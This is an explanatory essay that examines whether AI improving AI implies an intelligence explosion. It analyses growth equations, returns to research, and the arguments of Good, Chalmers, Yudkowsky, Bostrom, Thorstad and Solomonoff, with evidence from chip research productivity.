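# Why a first self-improvement does not by itself imply an intelligence explosion

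## How a first improvement differs from lasting acceleration

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause one, and the question has since become practical. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They expect AI to take over most, and possibly all, of those companies' research and development within a few years.

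A feedback loop, in which a process's output becomes a later input to the same process, is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have one. AI has had such loops for a long time. Whether they lead to an explosion depends on how strong they are compared with the growing difficulty of the work.

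### Five claims about AI improving AI

People use the sentence "AI is improving AI" for at least five different claims.

The weakest claim is that AI has improved AI once. In 2022, for instance, an AI system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing. Such a gain makes the next model a little cheaper to train, but it leaves open whether a second gain of the same size exists, or how long it would take to find. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord deliberately uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

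A second claim is that research has become faster by a fixed factor. Suppose coding assistants let every researcher do in one day what used to take two. The pace of progress would rise once, then stay at that new level until another tool sped up research again.

In exponential growth, progress continues at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years, but its percentage growth in the third year is the same as in the first.

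Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. It means that the growth rate keeps rising even when outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, stay fixed. This condition matters because a company can also speed up its progress without any help from AI, by hiring at an ever faster rate.

The most extreme claim is singular growth, in which a model of AI progress reaches infinity at a finite date. Certain equations have this property, but Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects it to happen in reality, since some limit would take over first. Growth can accelerate without being singular. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on, growth would accelerate forever, but the measure would still be finite on every date. Ord also shows that a loop in which each round takes some minimum time can accelerate but can never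 reach infinity.

Differing definitions of "intelligence explosion" add to the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for growth to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress compressed into months. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to expect one. The second, broader meaning is more useful because the infinity is a mathematical artefact.

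### Exponential progress without a self-driven loop

AI progress was already roughly exponential before AI did much of the research, and its inputs were growing exponentially too. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

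A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore has two possible explanations. Teams and budgets may be growing while further progress gets harder, or a self-improvement loop may be sustaining itself at exactly the break-even rate. To tell these apart, one has to ask what would happen if the outside inputs stopped growing, and an equation helps answer that.

The usual one comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe how new ideas raise an economy's productivity. In the form that Ord uses, it is:

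dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability, compared with a starting date. If a model that once needed 1,000 chips for a month now needs 500, A has doubled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

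The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers pursue the same idea and others wait for a colleague's result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites an analysis of many earlier economic studies that found the effect to be fairly strong.

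The exponent β (beta) describes how ideas get harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β were zero, a team of fixed size could keep up the same percentage growth forever. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. With β = 0.6, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a third, so the next doubling takes about 1.5 times as long.

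Steady exponential growth is still possible if L keeps growing. More labour raises the growth rate and rising difficulty lowers it, and the two effects cancel when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. For example, if λ and β are both 0.6 and the research workforce triples every year, efficiency also triples every year, doubling about every 7.6 months. If the workforce then stops growing, the next three doublings take roughly 9, 14 and 22 months. The earlier exponential growth was sustained by the expanding workforce, not by efficiency gains feeding back into research.

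Under the same equation, a one-time speed-up raises the growth rate only temporarily. A tool that doubles every researcher's output doubles δ, which at first doubles the growth rate. But the long-run rate is λ/β times the growth rate of L, and does not depend on δ. In the example with the tripling workforce, growth gradually returns to its old rate, leaving efficiency about three times as high as it would have been on the same date without the tool. While the faster phase lasts, it could easily be mistaken for the start of a lasting acceleration.

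Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, written r. Erdil and colleagues explain r as the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input, once both have settled into exponential growth. Equivalently, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

### The threshold when AI supplies the labour

So far L has come from outside the loop, from people a company must hire. The argument for an explosion starts to apply when AI does the research and the loop itself supplies L.

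*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the difference with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the pair will take three months, and progress is slowing. If it needs three, they will take a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. At four papers, the doubling takes two months again and the pace is unchanged. The work gets harder in all three cases, but progress speeds up only when the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two, which is how much the workforce grew.

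The algebra follows the same path. Let C be the computing power available for running AI researchers, and hold it fixed. Suppose that AI can do every part of the research. When efficiency doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same chips run twice as many. Labour is then proportional to computing power times efficiency:

L = C · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

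dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

How the growth rate changes depends on the exponent 1+λ−β. If it equals 1, the speed of progress is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially. If it is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If it is above 1, the percentage growth rate increases as A rises, even if nobody adds staff or chips. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is equivalent to r = λ/β being greater than 1 because β is positive.

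Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 2^λ times as fast. It also uses up easy ideas, which makes the next proportional gain 2^β times as hard. Progress accelerates only if the first factor is larger than the second, so getting from "AI improves AI" to "progress keeps accelerating" requires the further premise that λ is greater than β. We can't determine either number from a single improvement, however impressive.

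The letter r stands for different quantities in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β, while Erdil and colleagues and Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, so either one leads to the same conclusion, but their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues also use the exponent, but call it the total elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to efficiency. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

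### One first step, three outcomes

Suppose AI has just taken over all the research at a company, λ is 0.6, and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The table gives the results, in months, for three values of β.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
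| Second doubling | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Third doubling | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Fourth doubling | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Fifth doubling | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Time for a 32-fold gain | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Time for a 1,024-fold gain | 81 | 40 | 23 |

At the end of month four, the three companies are indistinguishable. In each, AI has doubled the efficiency of AI without human researchers, which most people would call a striking case of recursive self-improvement. In the other two companies, the second doubling comes little more than two weeks earlier or later than in the steady case, and real measurements of efficiency are too rough to detect a gap of that size. The difference becomes obvious only after several rounds.

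When β is 0.4, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the infinite series adds up to about 31 months. This is the singular growth described earlier, in which efficiency on paper passes every finite level before month 31. In practice, the equation must stop fitting before then.

The threshold determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but it indicates much less about how fast that happens. With β = 0.58, r is just above 1 and growth accelerates, but a 1,024-fold gain still takes about 38 months, compared with 40 in the steady case. That difference is too small to call an explosion. The speed also depends on λ. When r is 1.5, the model reaches infinity after about 19 months with λ = 1, instead of 31.

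Progress below the threshold can still be fast for some time. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress is slowing, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year. Someone living through that year might reasonably say that years of progress had happened in months. The pace can jump dramatically when a very large AI workforce first replaces a small human one, whatever happens to the growth rate afterwards.

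### What the simple threshold assumes

The condition r > 1 applies to a simplified case, whose assumption furthest from present practice is that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, in which r, the returns to research, multiplied by a measure of how strongly research effort responds to better AI, must exceed 1. Under L = C·A, 1% more efficiency means 1% more labour. The response can be much weaker while people still do part of the work. If 1% more efficiency adds only 0.5% to total research effort, r has to be above 2 before progress sustains its own acceleration. So a company could have returns well above 1, and AI that speeds up its research, and still be below the threshold.

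The equation also treats better AI as more AI. This is right for cheaper copies of the same system but a guess for smarter systems, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption that effective labour rises in proportion "potentially questionable". They note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case gains in quality would count for more than the equation allows. Ord observes that the model really describes an explosion of labour, and suggests reading it as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That reading seems fair only if nothing else is in short supply, since the equation has no term for data or for the computing power that experiments use.

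Finally, λ and β may change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the condition for acceleration holds for a time and then fails. Suppose training a model consists of two steps that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double, and it would not rise further until someone improved the other step. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, r must eventually fall below 1 everywhere because computation has physical limits. No one knows how much progress is possible before then.

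## I. J. Good's 1965 argument and the premise it leaves out

The argument that started the debate contains nothing like the condition that λ must exceed β. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made it in a few sentences of a paper called "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
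2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. Good asserts the move from the third to the fourth with the word "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the reasoning behind it. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine, being a better designer than people, could design something better than itself. The second machine would be a better designer still and could produce a third. If every machine does what it can, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

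Even if every step in that chain holds, calling each machine "better" than the last only ranks them. It doesn't specify how much better each one is or how long it takes to build, and an explosion depends on both.

*The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) recounts a parody of the argument by a teacher who attended one of Chalmers's talks. If we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, since teaching teachers is part of a teacher's work, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. No one expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain may limit teaching ability anyway. A defender of Good can answer that machine designers, unlike teachers, can rebuild the brain. That may be true, but Good's passage offers no evidence for this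 further claim about machine design.

### Endless improvement without an explosion

Good's first three steps can all be true without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, followed by 117.5, 118.75 and so on. Each gain is half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one and the process never stops, but no machine ever scores 120, because the gains always total less than 20. If the gains are instead percentages that compound, the ceiling is about 21% above the starting point.

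When each gain is a fraction q of the one before, the total gain is the first gain divided by 1 − q. A first gain of 10 leads to a total of 20 if q is 0.5, 100 if q is 0.9, and 1,000 if q is 0.99. So the total always has a ceiling when q is below 1, but the ceiling can be very high.

Growth can also disappoint without any ceiling. The computer scientist Edward Felten gave an example in 2018 on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre. He supposed that a machine's intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm:

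dI/dt = c · log I

If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, that rate rises very slowly. A machine that gains 2 points a month at an intelligence of 100 would gain 4 a month at 10,000 and 6 at a million. Its monthly gains keep growing, but its percentage growth falls from 2% a month at 100 to 0.04% at 10,000. Over a long time T, its intelligence grows roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

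Felten used computer chess as his model. For more than 30 years, computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, while the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line. He found it very plausible, though not certain, that designing machines would show the same diminishing returns.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because of how chess ratings work. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, which is odds of 16 to 9. Another 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers concedes more generally that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an explosion works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. A forecast of an explosion therefore means little until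 its author names the quantity that will explode. Algorithmic efficiency is a better candidate than intelligence because it has a natural unit, the amount of computing power saved.

### Whether better machines are proportionately better designers

Chalmers tried to supply the missing step. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He defines δ (delta) as the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and the people or machine that created it. He counts a later machine as a new generation only if it is more intelligent than its own designer by at least δ.

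This stipulation excludes the shrinking series. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller gains would reach a limit, Chalmers replied that his definitions already ruled such gains out. That answers the formal objection, but the argument then depends entirely on the premise that every machine can build a successor good enough to meet those definitions.

To support that premise, Chalmers proposes the proportionality thesis, which he calls the argument's most crucial assumption: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his formal version, G(x) is the level of some ability in a system x, and G′(x) is the highest level of that ability in anything x could create. The thesis then says that, for any system a that is more able than a system b:

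G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose people score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10% better than its creators, so by the thesis it can build one at least 10% better than their best work, with a score of at least 121. The next machine scores at least 133. After 49 generations, the score is more than 100 times the human level.

G need not be general intelligence. Chalmers suggests it could be programming ability, and says the process could in principle start from a system well below human level if that system could improve itself. This makes his version more relevant to existing AI than Good's, which begins with a machine that already far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.

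The thesis specifies the size of each step but not how long it takes. If every generation takes a month, the 49 generations take about four years, and growth is exponential. If the first takes a month and each later one takes 20% longer than the last, they take more than 3,000 years. Chalmers gets a quick result by separately assuming that the machines will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

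He offers little direct evidence for proportionality. He expects a 10% gain in ability to lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and therefore to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. He also argues that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

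In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two good objections to the Turing example. First, the example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. Second, it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and the computers he designed could not design anything.

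Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. Two years later, replying to 26 commentaries on his paper, he regretted that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument's success might depend largely on it.

### Reinvested thinking and the chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, treats the missing premise as a question about investment. He asks what happens when an AI uses its thinking to get more computing power or better algorithms, then uses the resulting extra thinking in the same way. The answer depends on how much extra thinking each round produces.

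The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a commercial example of a poor return. A manufacturer with production costs of $10 million a year spends $5 million on research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The savings can pay for more research, so the company has a feedback loop, but it is very weak.

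Yudkowsky illustrates the same idea with a nuclear reactor, though he insists he is not arguing by analogy. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons that each one leads to in the next round. If k is 0.5, 100 neutrons lead to 50, then 25, and the reaction dies out, like the series of shrinking gains. If k is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

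Enrico Fermi's team started the first such reaction in Chicago in December 1942, with k at 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and k would have been below 1 without them. Had the immediate neutrons alone brought k to 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast, with the same return per round. Good's argument leaves out both the return on each round and the time each round takes.

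Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. The argument for this is that many computing problems require exponentially more work for each further step in performance. If the gain from work equals its natural logarithm, a million units of work yield about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those raises the yield by only about 0.00001. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. Yudkowsky expects an "intelligence explosion", in which k is much greater than 1 and each round is short because an AI can rewrite its own software without waiting for a new chip factory.

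Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Evolution seems to have gotten steady returns from a blind, inefficient search, and he reasons that a mind that could direct the search, and get better at directing it, should do far more.

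This can be made more exact. Let P be the total effort spent on improving a mind, and suppose that intelligence rises as P^a, where a is some fixed number. Evolution adds to P at a steady rate. A self-improving mind adds to it at a rate that depends on its own intelligence:

dP/dt = P^a

Growth accelerates only if a is above 1, as with r in Jones's equation. Yudkowsky reads the evolutionary record as showing linear or moderately better than linear returns, which would put a at or slightly above that threshold.

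We can't tell from fossils which side of the border is right. Yudkowsky acknowledges that selection for intelligence probably strengthened during human evolution, which would make the returns look better than they were. He also thinks the problem is almost certainly not equally hard for evolution and for engineers. And on planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence, no one exists to observe the failure. The fossil record is evidence against an extreme fizzle, in which each gain in intelligence takes ten times as much effort as the last, but a value of 0.9 would fit it about as well as 1.1.

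### Gains inside one system

In Yudkowsky's picture, one AI reinvests its own gains. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in late 2008, in an exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. According to the summary in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. In his view, many people invent many technologies, and each becomes a starting point for the others, as gears led to the steam engine and then the railway.

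On this view, improvements do compound, but across a whole economy. In Yudkowsky's account, which he attributes to Hanson without claiming Hanson's endorsement, no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science, and this would still be true of the first AI as capable as a human. That AI would get most of its improvements from everyone else's work.

The threshold for returns rises as the AI's share of the research falls. An AI that does 1% of the research on which its own improvement depends would need returns above 100, instead of above 1, for its own gains to sustain an acceleration.

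Yudkowsky answers that past inventors could not use their inventions to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they think. He argues that an AI could do all of this, so its growth should be much steeper than a human economy's. He also expects the biggest gains to come from better algorithms, which a single project can discover and apply by itself.

The strength of Hanson's point depends on how much of the relevant work one system, or one company running many copies of it, can do internally. The point is strong when AI is one tool among thousands, but it weakens as AI takes over more of the work in a leading laboratory, although even there outsiders still supply the chips and much of the science. Someone who agrees with Hanson can still expect fast change. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double in size every one to twelve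 months.

### Rising effort against rising difficulty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes the contest between effort and difficulty as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed for one more unit of intelligence. The equation is true by definition, so any prediction has to come from how the two quantities change as AI improves.

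*Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, summarises his argument that AI will at some point supply much of the optimisation power itself. From then on, he argues, smarter AI will supply more optimisation power, which will make AI smarter still. Bostrom also thinks recalcitrance is likely to fall. He concludes that a rapid rise to superintelligence is probable, though he doesn't exclude a slow one.

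In one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and reaches infinity at 18. Those figures follow from three assumptions. Outside researchers contribute a constant amount of effort, the AI matches them at the start and then contributes in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. With intelligence I and recalcitrance R both starting at 1, and c set at about 0.0385 a month, the equation is:

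dI/dt = c · (1 + I) / R

The table keeps everything else the same and changes only what happens to recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (R = 1/I) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant (R = 1) | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises (R = I) | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

All three cases start at the same speed, and in all three the AI puts more and more effort into improving itself. Bostrom's crossover happens in each case, but only the first leads to an explosion within two years.

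So the model requires good evidence that recalcitrance is falling, and Bostrom looks for it in history. He supposes that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with progress in chips and software, while the effort spent on them stayed about constant. If constant effort produces a constant percentage gain, each unit of intelligence must be getting easier to add.

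Thorstad objects that the research effort behind better chips rose enormously, and that a computer with twice as many transistors is not twice as intelligent. With those corrections, the history of chip improvement suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance include quick improvements to the first computer emulation of a human brain, letting an AI read the whole Library of Congress, and running it on more hardware. These are plausible, but most are gains that a developer can make only once. A reader in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion similarly objected that unused hardware and unread text are one-off opportunities that developers had probably already used up. The reader concluded that the case for a fast rise had to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power. This corresponds to the middle row of the table, where a thousandfold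 gain in 13 years would be astonishing but is still steady exponential growth.

### How long the growth has to last

Thorstad's general objections apply to all three attempts. He disputes the claim that growth in machine intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that fast growth often flattens out. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

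He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, for machines as much as for people. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Unlike a new drug, though, better AI can do further research in its own field. Jones's equation already includes rising difficulty, as β, so the objection succeeds only if β is larger than λ, and drug research can't show whether it is.

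He also worries about bottlenecks, because the steps that no one can speed up limit the gain from speeding up the others. This limit holds for any fixed procedure. Yudkowsky would reply that an intelligent system can look for a different procedure. That is possible for some software, but it helps little when the slow step is building a factory.

Thorstad adds that physical limits and scarce resources eventually slow all growth. Chalmers agrees, but thinks it would be very surprising if evolution had stopped near the highest intelligence that physics allows. A limit matters much less if it is far above human intelligence.

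Thorstad's last objection is close to Felten's. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains on the usual measures. He challenges believers in an explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who predicts exploding intelligence, but it has less force against the loop in Jones's equation, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and not on chess ratings.

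The strongest reply to Thorstad is that growth doesn't have to continue forever. Chalmers's thesis covers only a limited number of generations, enough to pass human ability by a wide margin. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

Chalmers also argues that if better algorithms soon run out, machines could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a system that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would transform the world even if it never designed anything more intelligent than itself. This is a serious point, but it does not support the argument from recursion, because the leap comes from speed and numbers, and the pace need not keep rising afterwards.

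If gains do shrink from one generation to the next, the outcome depends on how quickly they shrink. With a first improvement of 10% and compounding gains, the ceiling is 1.21 times the starting level if each percentage gain is half the previous one, about 7 times if each is 95% of the previous one, and about 130 times if each is 98%. Thorstad is right that a small rate of decline has a large effect over many rounds, as the difference between 95% and 98% shows. Yet in the 98% case, machines still pass 100 times their starting level after about 144 generations, even though the gains shrink in every generation. That would take 144 years at one generation a year, but less than three years at one a week.

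## Computers that help design computers

The computer chip industry has relied on a feedback loop for more than half a century. Engineers design each generation of chips on computers built from the previous one, using software that lays out circuits and simulates their behaviour. Faster computers run better design software, which helps engineers make faster computers. Chan and colleagues cite chips and chip design tools as a past technology with such a loop.

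Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, the number doubled more than 20 times between 1971 and 2014, so the loop of computers helping to design computers had many rounds to accelerate.

### Solomonoff's four years to infinity

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out what might happen if machines joined the researchers who improve computers. Ord gives a simplified version of the model. Suppose digital researchers do all the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes them two years. They then move to the new computers, where they work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, computers become infinitely fast after four years.

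The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), has two equations. In them, c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, yearly spending on artificial researchers is R, and k is a constant:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = k · c

Under the first equation, the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. Under the second, the percentage growth of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose k so that people alone would double x every four years.

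Suppose the yearly budget could buy, at the starting price, as many artificial researchers as there are human ones. The model then reaches infinity after a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the explosion take less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop.

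Solomonoff did not expect infinite growth, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought at least hundredfold growth was very likely within the 11 years. He also pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies arrived, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He admitted that believing in technologies nobody had discovered yet was "a faith based on performance of the past".

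The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find out how far such a model could be weakened before it no longer reached infinity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, but rejected this as too optimistic because many discoveries make earlier ones obsolete. He then assumed that the world's computing power grows only as the square of its knowledge, and that computers add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. To his surprise, the model still reached infinity. When computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential.

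*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) uses the equation dx/dt = x^p, with x starting at 1. For any p above 1, x reaches infinity in a finite time, but that time gets longer as p approaches 1. It takes 1 unit of time when p is 2, 10 units when p is 1.1, and 100 units when p is 1.01.

Ord restates the weaker condition in terms of generations of machines. In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, each generation is twice as fast as the one before. The total time for all the generations would still be finite if the second were 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times, and so on, even though by the hundredth generation each new machine is only about 2% faster than the last. If the second is only twice as fast as the first, the third three times, the fourth four times, and so on, the total time is infinite.

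These models had critics from the start. Hal Finney, in a message that Hanson (1999) quoted in an online discussion, objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Yudkowsky had published a version in which computing speeds double every 18 months of researchers' time, but he called it an illustration of feedback and not a plausible scenario in an email (Yudkowsky, 1998). He saw no reason to assume the 18-month doubling would continue forever. He still considered the projection pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed.

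### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

Solomonoff's second equation assumes that the same number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on several industries, including chips, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Jones is the economist who devised the growth equation used earlier.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as percentage growth divided by the number of researchers. The working-paper version of their study (2017) describes how they measured it for chips. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of men with a college degree to get the number of researchers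 the money could have hired. This method includes spending on laboratories and machines, and gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less.

Between 1971 and 2014, this effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Instead it grew at about 35% a year throughout, compounded continuously, doubling every two years. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

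Other ways of counting the industry's research give a fall of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects the company's own growth. The result would be misleading if the economists had missed much of the early research, which they tried to avoid by including once-prominent firms such as Fairchild.

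Chip density kept doubling on schedule because the industry kept adding research effort. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β, the exponent in Jones's equation for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.2 for chips. With that value, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have risen by a factor of about 1,000 by 2014, instead of about 3 million.

These figures already include any help that engineers got from better computers. Design software that makes an engineer more productive raises measured research productivity, which fell anyway. So the loop existed, but it was too weak to offset the growing difficulty of the work, and it took more people to make up the difference.

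*Must-Read*, a short commentary from the economics think tank Equitable Growth, argues that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it should be no surprise that doubling their density again took 25 times as many researchers. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity had soared. Exponential growth is still the right baseline for judging whether a loop accelerates, though the commentary's complaint about the word "harder" is fair.

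### What the chip record implies about full automation

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that computers did only part of the design work. They simulated circuits and checked layouts, while people chose the goals, invented the new materials and manufacturing methods, and decided what to try next. The people did not get faster as the computers did. Chan and colleagues suggest that a software-driven explosion may differ from past loops because AI would do a growing share of the work of producing its successor.

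The chip data support this reply better than the 18-fold figure suggests. With a β of 0.2, each doubling of density took only about 15% more research effort than the one before. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4, so each doubling of productivity takes more than ten times the effort of the last. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because density doubled so often.

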